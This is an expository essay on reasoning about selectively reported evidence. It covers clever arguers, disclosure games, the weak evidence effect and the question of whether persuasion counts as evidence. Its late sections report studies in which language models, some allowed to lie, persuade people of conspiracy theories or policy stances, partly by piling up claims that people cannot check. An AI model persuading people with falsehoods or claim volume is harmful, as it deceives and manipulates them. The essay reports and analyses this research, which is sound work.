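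The conclusion itself shows only which owner bid more, since the arguer would have written it whatever the signs were. Yudkowsky compares him with a curious inquirer who first lists all the signs of both boxes and then writes the probability they support, say 85% for box B. Different signs would have led her to write a different number. The winning bid could also be a clue, since owners might bid more if they think there is a good case for their box, or if they worry that there isn't. But if they can't interpret the signs, their bids are no evidence about the diamond.

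A buyer who can't see the boxes can still learn something from the list of signs. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky adds that the law forbids the arguer to say anything false, so the number of signs the arguer can name depends partly on where the diamond is. How much the buyer learns depends on how many signs the arguer had to choose from.

### The size of the pool

Let H be the hypothesis that box B contains the diamond, with a prior of 1/2. Suppose that each sign favours box B with probability 0.7 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false, independently of the other signs. (These figures are illustrative, as are all others in this section without a named source.) The arguer has checked every sign in the pool and names all those that favour box B, of which there are five.

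Each favourable sign multiplies the odds of H by 7/3, and each unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7. If the pool held n signs and the arguer named k of them, the buyer can infer that the other n − k were unfavourable. The odds of H are therefore

(7/3)^k × (3/7)^(n − k) = (7/3)^(2k − n)

| Signs in the pool | Chance of exactly five favourable signs if H is true | Chance if H is false | Posterior for H |
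|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.2% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 10.3% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 17.9% | 0.02% |

Naive conditioning on the five signs gives 98.6% in every row. But however long the list is, it supports H only if it covers more than half the pool. For example, fifty favourable signs out of 120 would be strong evidence against box B.

A buyer who doesn't know the size of the pool can give each possible size a probability. If 5, 10 and 20 are equally likely beforehand, the buyer adds up each column of chances, which gives 27.1% if H is true and 28.4% if it is false. The posterior for H is 27.1/(27.1 + 28.4), or about 49%. So five true signs in favour of box B barely change this buyer's belief, even though each is good evidence by itself.

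That answer depends heavily on which pool sizes the buyer considers. A buyer who ruled out a pool of 20 and thought 5 and 10 equally likely would arrive at 72%. The list is little help in choosing among the three sizes, because five signs are a fairly common result for all of them. After hearing the list, the buyer should still give each size a probability of about a third.

Yudkowsky warns against using this reasoning to dismiss unwelcome evidence just because someone selected it. If the buyer can inspect the boxes and add up all the signs, the arguer's choices no longer matter. He argues that people who are annoyed by an opposing argument usually know the subject already, including their own side's best evidence. They have no reason to suppose that the opponent is hiding more signs in their favour, so they should not discount the opponent's facts. This is correct but incomplete, because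 someone can know their own side's favourite points without knowing how many facts there were to choose from. The people most at risk of being misled are those hearing about a question for the first time, from one side only.

### A filter that costs nothing

A seller who would have hidden a bad result can still provide evidence that keeps its full value, as could the researcher who allowed herself a single batch of coin flips. Suppose the buyer knows that there is only one relevant test. The owner of box B runs it with probability 0.8, whether or not the box contains the diamond, and publishes the result only if it is favourable. As before, a favourable result has probability 0.7 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false.

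The chance of a published result is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 if H is true and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if H is false. The ratio is 7/3, the same as for the result itself, so publication raises the probability of H from 50% to 70%.

The owner's selectiveness instead affects what silence means. The owner publishes nothing with probability 0.44 if H is true and 0.76 if it is false, so silence lowers the probability of H from 50% to 0.44/(0.44 + 0.76), or about 37%. If the owner always ran the test, silence would mean the result was unfavourable, and the probability of H would fall to 30%. If the owner never ran it, silence would leave the probability at 50%. In general, if the owner runs the test with probability r, the probability of H after silence is (1 − 0.7r)/(2 − r).

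These figures change if the owner's decision to run the test depends on what the owner knows. Suppose an owner who has the diamond runs the test with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't runs it with probability 0.6. The probability of publication is then 0.63 if the owner has the diamond and 0.18 if not, so the posterior probability of H is 78%.

A published success is weaker evidence when researchers made other attempts that they didn't report. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, consider a study that succeeds 20% of the time if a hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. If researchers ran only one study and it succeeded, the probability of the hypothesis rises from 20% to 50%. If they ran five and published only the successes, learning that at least one succeeded raises it to about 43%. Learning that exactly one of the five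 succeeded raises it only to about 33%, because the four failures count against the hypothesis.

### Why silence can mean the worst

Economists study these problems as disclosure games, in which someone with private information decides whether to reveal it to someone who will act on it. The classic analysis is in two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Their central idea is that a buyer should treat a seller's silence as bad news. If everyone reasons this way, silence comes to mean the worst possible news.

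Suppose a product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost, but can't fake the proof. Buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. Silence then becomes less and less attractive:

1. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, they would pay 3. Sellers of quality 4 and 5 would do better by proving it.
2. A silent seller must therefore have quality 1, 2 or 3, so buyers would pay 2. Sellers of quality 3 would now speak up.
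3. That leaves 1 and 2, and a price of 1.5. Sellers of quality 2 would speak up as well.
4. Only quality 1 is left, so buyers pay 1 for anything whose seller stays silent.

Milgrom wrote in the abstract of a 1979 draft that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. This surprisingly optimistic result, often called unravelling, implies that the seller's selfishness does no harm, because buyers learn the quality of every product without a law to force disclosure.

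The argument requires buyers to know that the seller has the information, can prove it, and would gain by proving good news. Even a modest cost of disclosure stops the process early. If proof costs 0.75 and buyers pay 1.5 when the seller stays silent, a seller of quality 3 still gains by disclosing. But disclosure would raise the price for a seller of quality 2 by only 0.5, so that seller stays silent, as does a seller of quality 1.

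Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, studied the case in which the source may have nothing to disclose. In his 1985 article, investors don't know whether a firm's manager has received information about the firm's value. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and look the same to them as a manager with no news.

The same five qualities show how this works. Suppose that half of all sellers have no information about their product, and so can't prove anything. If the informed sellers of quality 1 and 2 also stay silent, the silent group consists of uninformed sellers, who make up 50% of all sellers and have an average quality of 3, and informed sellers of poor products, who make up 20% and have an average quality of 1.5. The overall average is

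(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5)/(0.5 + 0.2) = 2.57

A seller of quality 2 prefers this price to the price for revealing the truth, and a seller of quality 3 doesn't, so the process stops there. Silence lowers the expected quality from 3 to 2.57, which is still well above the lowest quality, 1. If 90% of sellers know their quality, only those of quality 1 gain by hiding it, and a silent seller gets about 1.71. The owner who ran a test with probability 0.8 might also have had nothing to report, so silence lowered the probability of H only to 37%, not to 30%.

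Buyers who can't judge what a seller knows may get help from the seller's rival. Yudkowsky says the theory behind most legal processes is that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person. Either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each piece of evidence. If the owner of box A hired a second arguer, that arguer would name every sign against box B. A buyer who heard five signs from each arguer would know that the pool held ten and that the probability of H was 50%. A buyer who heard five signs for box B and none against would know that the probability of H was 98.6%. Yudkowsky thinks that two such arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two boxes, but that real questions often have more than two sides.

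Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined this theory in 1986 and found that a sophisticated listener who knows what a source could reveal, and what the source wants, may not need competing sources. For a naive or poorly informed listener, competition can be enough if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed, but in general it isn't. The two arguers at the auction, for example, disagree about where the diamond is, but neither would mention a sign that it was flawed.

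### How people read silence

Unravelling requires buyers to be sceptical. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender had private information and could choose to show it to a receiver. They also asked both players what they believed about each other. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their decisions.

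The senders' beliefs help explain why unravelling failed. How much a sender withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. If buyers in the earlier market instead paid 2.2 when a seller was silent, sellers of quality 2 would make more by saying nothing, so their silence wouldn't be a mistake. The silent products would then be worth 1.5 on average, and buyers would overpay by 0.7.

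The role of feedback limits how far the result extends. Receivers may learn what silence means if they repeatedly find out what silent senders were hiding. Outside the laboratory, people often don't find out what a source left unsaid, so they may have few chances to correct themselves. But real sources often have innocent reasons for silence, so the scepticism that would be correct in the laboratory could be excessive elsewhere.

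### When the arguer stops

When an arguer names several signs and then stops, his silence about further signs is also evidence. In a comment on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says that the buyer's belief in box B should start at 0.5, rise with each point, and drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because that shows he has no more points to make.

We can put numbers on this using the pool of ten signs. In the middle column below, the buyer has heard a given number of favourable signs and doesn't know whether another will follow. In the right-hand column, the arguer has just finished.

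| Signs named | Probability of H while he may have more | Probability of H once he concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 50.7% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 86.4% | 50% |
| 7 | 98.4% | 96.7% |

The first sign hardly matters, since at least one of ten signs will almost always be favourable wherever the diamond is. Later signs matter more because they are harder to find if box B is empty. The probability falls when the list ends, sharply if the list is short and only slightly if it is long.

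A commenter called Tom_Breton proposed that the buyer's belief should instead fall as soon as the arguer begins, to compensate for the one-sided case to come, and then rise with each point. It would pass 0.5 when the case was as strong as one would expect if the two boxes were equally likely. Yudkowsky replied that this rising quantity is what the buyer would believe if the arguer stopped at that moment. It corresponds to the right-hand column.

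Another commenter, g, supported Yudkowsky with a thought experiment in which lightning kills the arguer just after he announces which box he favours. The buyer has learned almost nothing about the diamond and should keep the probability very close to 1/2, so the announcement can't have lowered it much.

The same example shows why an interruption differs from a conclusion, a distinction that a third commenter, JDM, found hard to accept. If lightning strikes after the fifth sign, the buyer should stay at 86.4%, because the timing of the lightning had nothing to do with how many signs were left. If the arguer ends his speech there, the buyer should drop to 50%. A strict time limit works like lightning. An arguer whose time runs out after five signs may have had more, and how strongly his five count again depends on how many he had to choose from. If there were 20, being cut off after five leaves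 H at only 57%.

Tom_Breton later raised a better objection, in which the arguer has to make a fixed, generous number of points and can always find filler if he runs out of good ones. He then never reveals that he has run out, yet common sense suggests that the buyer's final belief should be about the same. g answered that the buyer would notice the limit approaching without any strong points and would lower their estimate before the end. g added that even without a limit, a run of poor points is a bad sign, since most people don't save their best material for last. Yudkowsky agreed. His claim that belief rises with every point therefore holds for signs of equal strength, as in the table, but not for an arguer who opens badly.

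The buyer's belief can rise with every point while the possible posteriors still average to the prior, because the next point is never certain to come. After four signs, the buyer gives H a probability of 73.8%. There is an 82% chance of a fifth sign, which would raise it to 86.4%, and an 18% chance that the arguer concludes, which would lower it to 15.5%. Weighted by their chances, these average to 73.8%. A commenter called Ursus had asked how belief could be expected to rise with every point under this averaging rule, and reasoned that the evidence should not change the buyer's mind at all, since the arguer will only ever present evidence for box B. Ursus would be right if the arguer were sure to have another equally good point whichever box held the diamond, because his points would then carry no information.

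All this assumes that the buyer knows whose side the arguer is on. Another commenter, Kingreaper, pointed out that the owner of box A could pay the arguer to make a deliberately bad case for box B. Statements that were all true would then fool a buyer who treats a weak case for box B as evidence for box A. A buyer who suspects this has to go back to assigning a probability to each possible reporting rule.

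The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2019, applied similar reasoning to long-running disputes. If someone stops arguing, listeners may conclude that they have run out of evidence, so both sides have a reason to keep arguing forever. Caplan suggests that people can avoid this by building a reputation for speaking only when they have something new to add. Their silence then means only that they have made their case. One of his readers objected that people also fall silent because defending an unpopular view damages their social standing. As with Dye's managers who have no news, the more common such people are, the less a listener can infer when someone stops talking.

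### Weak points in favour

Caplan also recommends asking whether evidence is stronger or weaker than expected. If someone sends you an article in support of a claim and its evidence is weaker than you expected, he says, you should become less confident in the claim. Another reader, Peter Gerdes, replied that this is wrong if "expected" means expected of an article that supports the claim. Even an article that is weaker than most such articles might be one that should make you more confident in the claim, because you hadn't expected to see one so soon.

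Both can be right. Suppose, for example, that a strong study in favour of a claim will appear this year with probability 40% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. A weak one will appear with probability 30% if the claim is true and 15% if it is false, and otherwise nothing will appear. Someone who starts at 50% and hears that a new study supports the claim should move to 78%. If they then read the study and find it weak, they should drop to 67%. Reading the study lowered their confidence, as Caplan says, but its existence still left them more confident than they were at the start.

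A weak point should lower belief in a claim only if the point is more probable when the claim is false than when it is true. This can happen when the listener expected to hear the best evidence available, as with the teacher who could praise only a student's punctuality. In *Biased information as anti-information*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2012) models each argument for a position as a number drawn from a bell curve centred on the true strength of the case. If the speaker picks arguments at random, any number above the listener's current estimate should raise that estimate. But if the speaker picks their best argument, the listener should treat it as an upper limit on the strength of the available arguments, so a moderately good one can lower the estimate.

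Gwern includes a calculation by nshepperd, a participant in an online chat. In it, the quality of an argument for a hypothesis follows a bell curve with a mean of 1.05 if the hypothesis is true and 0.95 if it is false, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An arguer presents his four best arguments, whose qualities are 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07, all above both means. The likelihood ratio is 1.29 in favour of the hypothesis if these are the best of six arguments, but 0.40 if they are the best of ten, in which case the same four arguments count against it.

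Taken at face value, the four arguments have a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.34. But each argument that the arguer left out must have a ratio below 1.07. The chance of that is 54% if the hypothesis is true and 73% if it is false, so each omission multiplies the combined ratio by about 0.74. Two omissions reduce it to 1.29, and six reduce it to 0.40. The third omission brings it below 1, where the evidence starts to count against the hypothesis.

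Gwern proposed the model as a possible defence of the "backfire effect", in which people who hear evidence against a belief come to hold it more strongly. This response could be correct if the evidence is weaker than the listener expected from a determined opponent, though psychologists usually treat it as irrational. Gwern also suggests that half-hearted arguing may be immoral, because the speaker enjoys arguing while the listener may end up further from the truth.

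The page is a set of notes, and Gwern marks his own confidence in it as "unlikely". He also records doubts about whether the effect exists. The best-known experiments, which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010, had small samples. A 2017 replication of one of their later studies, on flu vaccines, found no backfire. In the chat, Gwern also raised the main difficulty with the model. Some people habitually give bad arguments, so hearing one from them shows little about whether better ones exist.

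### The Stick Contest

The weak evidence effect occurs when a weak point in favour of a conclusion makes people believe the conclusion less. For example, a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence may leave a juror more inclined to acquit. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether the effect depends on what people expect of the speaker.

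Their experiment used a game called the Stick Contest. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge decides whether their average length is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see all five sticks, and each shows the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge decides "above", and the other wins if the judge decides "below". The judge knows all this. A 6-inch stick from the first contestant is therefore weak evidence in that contestant's favour, as is a 4-inch stick from the second.

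The researchers recruited 804 people online and analysed responses from the 723 who finished the task and passed attention checks. Participants first saw five example sticks, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches long, and said which they thought each contestant would choose to show. They then took the role of judge, saw one stick, and marked their belief on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how strong this first piece of evidence was.

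About two-thirds of the participants (485) expected contestants to show their strongest stick. Weak evidence backfired with this group. Their average answer after seeing it was 34.7, where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant who showed the stick. The average was 50.1 among the other 238 participants, who did not expect the strongest stick.

The first group's answers seem cautious compared with an exact calculation. If each stick is equally likely to be any length from 1 to 9 inches, and the first contestant is certain to show the longest, then a 6-inch stick means the other four are all shorter. The chance that the average is above 5 inches is then only 1 in 24, or about 4%. If the contestant had picked the 6-inch stick at random, the chance would be about 58%. Participants who expected to see the longest stick therefore adjusted their answers in the right direction, but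 by much less than they should have if they were certain of that expectation, which they may well not have been.

Barnett and colleagues modelled this kind of doubt. In their model, the listener imagines a speaker who chooses among true statements, and a parameter β sets how strongly the speaker favours persuasive ones. If β is 0, the speaker chooses at random and the listener can take the evidence at face value. As β grows, the speaker becomes more likely to show the strongest evidence, and the weak evidence effect spreads to longer sticks. The best fit to the participants' answers had a β of 2.26. It classified almost all of those who expected the strongest stick as reasoning about the speaker in this way, and most of the others as taking the evidence at face value.

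The difference between the two groups is good evidence that expectations about the speaker matter. The comparison with rival models is less decisive. The closest rival assumes only that people lower their belief when evidence falls short of some minimum strength, whoever supplies it. On a standard measure where lower is better, it scored −13.3 and the winning model scored −16.4, each with a standard error above 9. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they measured expectations without manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as motivation. Everyone answered the questions about the contestants first, which may have prompted some participants to think about strategy when they became the judge.

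Contestants could also anticipate how the judge will reason. If the judge isn't sure which side a contestant is on, the contestant may avoid the strongest stick to look neutral. The researchers suspect that some participants who did not expect the strongest stick reasoned this way.

### Blurry photographs

Weak evidence can count against a claim even when nobody has picked it out as the best available. Chikina and Pegden imagine a village at the edge of a forest, where people search for animals known only from legend. The village museum displays every photograph they have taken. If an animal has no photographs, nobody may have looked for it. If it has dozens of blurry photographs and no clear one, many people must have looked, and one of them would probably have taken a clear picture by now if the animal were real. Each new blurry photograph is further evidence that people are interested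 in the animal, so the lack of a clear one counts more strongly against its existence.

In Chikina and Pegden's mathematical version, researchers can run weak or strong studies of a hypothesis and publish only the successes. They run more studies of both kinds when interest in the hypothesis is higher, but an outside observer doesn't know how high it is. Chikina and Pegden prove that if the observer is uncertain enough about this, each additional success from a weak study makes the hypothesis less probable. They call this the improvable evidence paradox.

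For their example, weak studies succeed 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false, and strong studies succeed 90% or 1% of the time. They measure the observer's uncertainty by dividing the variance of the interest level by its mean, where an interest level of 10 means that researchers run 10 strong studies on average. With these success rates, the paradox occurs when the result is above about 3.5. (The paper prints 3.7, because its calculation uses 0.4 in one place where the weak studies' success rate of 0.2 belongs.)

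The table applies their model to two fields in which researchers run weak and strong studies equally often. In both, the interest level follows an exponential distribution, whose variance divided by its mean equals the mean. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%.

| Published successes | Average interest level of 1 | Average interest level of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 12% |
| One weak | 50% | 7% |
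| Two weak | 67% | 4% |

In the first field, strong studies are rare enough that their absence means little, so weak successes still support the hypothesis. In the second, an observer expects about ten strong studies, and nine in ten of those should succeed if the hypothesis is true. Publishing nothing therefore counts against the hypothesis, and each weak success counts further against it by ruling out the explanation that nobody was interested. A single strong success with no weak ones would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 62%.

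Chikina and Pegden think this is one reason why meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, can lead to overconfident conclusions when they combine small, barely significant findings. The effect should be greatest where better evidence would be cheap to collect, as in online surveys, where recruiting more people is easy. It should be much weaker for studies that need invasive measurements or treatments, because each additional patient is costly and a lack of strong evidence is less surprising.

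## Does a persuasive argument count as evidence?

Advocates rarely just list facts. They also arrange them into an argument, which can change a listener's mind in more ways than a list can. Suppose a witness says she bought a watch from a certain shop on 14 March 2021. The defence lawyer points out that the shop never opens on Sundays, and that 14 March 2021 was a Sunday. A juror could learn three things from this:

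- a new fact, that the shop never opens on Sundays
- a logical connection, because the juror could have worked out the weekday from today's date and the rules of the calendar, but hadn't
- the fact that the lawyer could produce a case this convincing

An ideal Bayesian reasoner can't learn the logical connection, because she already knows it. In probability theory, a logical truth has probability 1, and a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. So she would have known all along that the date was a Sunday. Real people haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know, and, as in Demski's example of the endless theorems, no computer program could do so either. A juror who had never thought about the weekday might give Sunday a probability of 1/7, and would be right to raise it to 1 after hearing the lawyer's argument.

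The ideal reasoner still learns from the facts, through the likelihood ratio of the reported fact, and from the lawyer's choice to present them, through the reporting factor. She doesn't need to adjust further for how convincing the argument felt. Ordinary readers often can't do that calculation and may know only that someone set out to convince them and succeeded. They can use the likelihood ratio of that event instead of weighing the details, but using both would count the same evidence twice.

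### How skill weakens a success

In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, a reply to *The Bottom Line*, dkl9 (2023) argues that convincing arguments are hard to make, and that an arguer with ordinary resources can't make one for many false claims. An arguer's success is therefore usually more likely if the claim is true.

The table gives three arguers and a reader who starts at 50%. (These figures are illustrative, as are all others in this section without a named source.)

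| Arguer | Finds a convincing case for true claims | Finds one for false claims | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% | 42% |
| Skilled | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Exceptional | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% | 17% |

A convincing argument is weaker evidence for a claim when it comes from a better arguer. If an exceptional arguer fails to make a convincing case, that is strong evidence against the claim, but this hardly ever happens.

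Skill can make a persuasive argument weaker evidence, because it lets the arguer choose among more arguments. Suppose that every true claim has a sound argument that convinces the reader, and that the reader overlooks the flaw in a bad argument 10% of the time. An arguer with only one bad argument for a false claim succeeds 10% of the time, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 10. Now suppose he has ten bad arguments, and has learned from practice on similar readers which of them will work. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. With thirty arguments, the chance is 96% and the ratio is 1.04. If the reader overlooked only 1% of flaws, the ratio with thirty arguments would be 3.8.

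dkl9 is right that a clever arguer's success can be evidence, but "weak" evidence could mean a likelihood ratio of 10 or one close to 1. The ratio could also be below 1, if arguers can invent better evidence for false claims than they can find for true ones. dkl9 remarks that someone who is easy to convince of falsehoods is "convinced by the wrong things", which is true but doesn't help readers who can't tell whether this describes them. At the end, dkl9 admits that they may have chosen the essay's conclusion in advance, and asks whether readers are convinced anyway. By the essay's own reasoning, whether readers should be convinced depends on how easily an equally clever essay could have convinced them of the opposite.

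### Learned helplessness

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defends people who don't accept the conclusion of a valid argument when it is unpopular or inconvenient. A friend had complained that he couldn't find people to hire who did, and called this the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander had read unorthodox books about ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that if false arguments sound as good to him as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they sound and keep his prior.

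In the model above, Alexander's situation has a likelihood ratio of 1. He and dkl9 would therefore agree about the calculation and disagree only about how often false claims come with convincing arguments. Alexander's advice is also nearly right for a ratio of 1.5 if the claim is initially improbable. At that ratio, a reader who gives an unorthodox theory of history a 1% chance and then finds a skilled arguer's book convincing should move only to about 1.5%.

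This policy has drawbacks. The reader needs a sensible prior, which in an unfamiliar subject usually means relying on specialists. The reader also has to give up arguments for opinions they already hold, since those would have sounded convincing too. Applying the policy everywhere would also prevent the reader from learning from arguments they can check.

### Measured success rates

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the rates in the model. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, who argued for the answer the researchers had assigned. In the final conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time.

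In one experiment, the advisor was either another participant or OpenAI's language model GPT-5. Human advisors persuaded people 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, a ratio of about 2. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.2. This fits the idea that successful persuasion is weaker evidence of being right when the advisor is more skilled, but the difference in how much being right helped the two kinds of advisor wasn't statistically significant. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4.5 succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, which is consistent with no difference between true and false answers.

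Participants' confidence in their own knowledge may explain part of the variation. The final question in the GPT-4.5 experiment was one they had felt unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. They were much more confident on the first question they discussed, and there GPT-4.5 succeeded 84% of the time for true answers and 57% for false ones, a ratio of about 1.5. These figures combine two experiments, and a third found no clear difference on first questions. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a question have little to help them detect a falsehood. If so, Alexander's advice would apply best to subjects on which a reader has no firm view.

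Another of their comparisons favours dkl9. Instead of having a conversation, some participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct. Among people who never learned whether the advice was right, this message persuaded 25% when it was true and 32% when it was false. A conversation persuaded 81% when the advice was true and 48% when it was false. Hearing the argument apparently helped people tell true answers from false ones, although each assistant was either always right or always wrong in these conversations, so its earlier advice may also have influenced people.

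These rates are only a substitute for the ones in the model. They measure the proportion of people who changed their answer to a particular question, while the model's rates are the proportion of claims for which an arguer could find a case that convinces a particular reader.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. In the first study, with 1,092 participants and a model without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories in the research as false, so on average the false side was about as persuasive as the true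 one.

Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against a theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, but if it holds up, being completely won over is better evidence than being slightly swayed. In another study, they told the model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11. A reader who knows that an arguer is following such a rule can treat being convinced as stronger evidence.

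### Persuasion on demand

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy stances, had a text conversation with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

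The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the stances and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement over the control group (points) | Additional increase with AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
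| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, which cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

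The fourth experiment gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. By then, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no longer a detectable effect on donations.

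The results show that anyone with access to such a system can produce expert-level persuasion on demand, at least in text. They also suggest that the system persuades partly through the speed at which it makes claims, which has nothing to do with whether its conclusion is true.

But these experiments don't show how often an AI could convince people of something false, because they tested policy stances, on which people can reasonably disagree, and didn't compare true conclusions with false ones. The overall success rate doesn't settle this either. Among participants who at first opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. An arguer who succeeded 48% of the time over equal numbers of true and false claims might succeed 48% of the time for each, or 90% of the time for true claims and 6% for false ones. The ratio of the true-claim rate to the false-claim rate would be 1 in the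 first case and 15 in the second. The ratio has to be near 1 only when the overall rate is close to 100%. At 97%, the arguer must succeed for at least 94% of false claims, so the ratio can't be above about 1.06.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were bad at noticing false statements. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is a good reason for readers to check the statements in an argument, although some of them can be false even if the conclusion is right.

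### Arguments the reader can check

If a paid advocate says that 2047 isn't prime because it equals 23 × 89, anyone can check the multiplication. Once they have, it doesn't matter who made the argument, what the advocate wanted to prove, or how many other arguments the advocate tried first.

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky argues that someone who has an argument itself has little left to learn from an expert's opinion of it. Experts' opinions are evidence because good arguments tend to exist for true claims and to convince experts. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenager with a criminal record each make a surprising claim about rocks, and a listener gives the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. Then both present full technical arguments of equal quality, and their references check out. If the listener can follow the arguments, the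 geologist should now have only a minor advantage.

He compares this to a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, you should put the chance that the pavement is slippery at 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is night doesn't change that.

An arguer's motive can become irrelevant in the same way, but only to a reader who has checked everything that matters. Checking a proof is enough, because no further fact can invalidate it. Most arguments about the world aren't proofs. The arguer who named five true signs in favour of box B could have left out fifteen against it, and checking the five wouldn't reveal this.

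A reader who can't check a premise is still relying on the source for it. Suppose a valid argument needs five independent premises, and the reader believes each with 90% confidence. The chance that all five are true is only 59%, so the argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least 59% likely. The premises may also deserve less than 90% confidence. When Costello and colleagues had a model with its ordinary safeguards argue for conspiracy theories, about 23% of its main checkable claims were false, or nearly three in a typical conversation. Yudkowsky accepts that some steps in an argument rest on intuitions that take decades of experience to acquire. A reader without that experience can't fully check those steps.

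He also accepts that a good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and that hearing the authority's own evidence doesn't make up for this. One remedy is to ask for the best case on the other side. Suppose the skilled arguer from the first table, who succeeds for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, argues for a claim and then against it, and that the two results are independent given whether the claim is true. If both cases are convincing, they cancel out and the probability returns to 50%. If only the case in favour is convincing, the odds are (0.9 × 0.4) to (0.6 × 0.1), or 6:1, and the probability is 86%. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says that in a way nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes.

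The remedy works less often against better arguers. The skilled arguer makes exactly one convincing case 42% of the time, compared with only 6% for the exceptional one, who otherwise usually leaves the reader's belief unchanged.

None of this justifies dismissing every unwelcome argument as the work of a clever arguer. As Yudkowsky says, if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. Selective dismissal also creates unwarranted confidence. Suppose a reader starting from even odds hears five independent, convincing arguments on each side from skilled arguers. If the reader gives each argument for the favored side a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and ignores the others, the odds rise to 7.6:1, or 88% confidence. Counting all ten arguments equally would leave the odds at 1:1. A discount for persuasive skill has to apply to both sides and shrink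 as the reader checks more of the argument.

### Facts the reader already knew

Suppose the juror walked past the shop every Sunday and already knew it was closed. The lawyer's argument contains no new facts, but the juror still learns that the date was a Sunday, and should doubt the witness just as much.

Philosophers call a version of this the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference. The observation already had a probability of 1, so conditioning on it again could not change anything, yet the result seemed to support the theory strongly.

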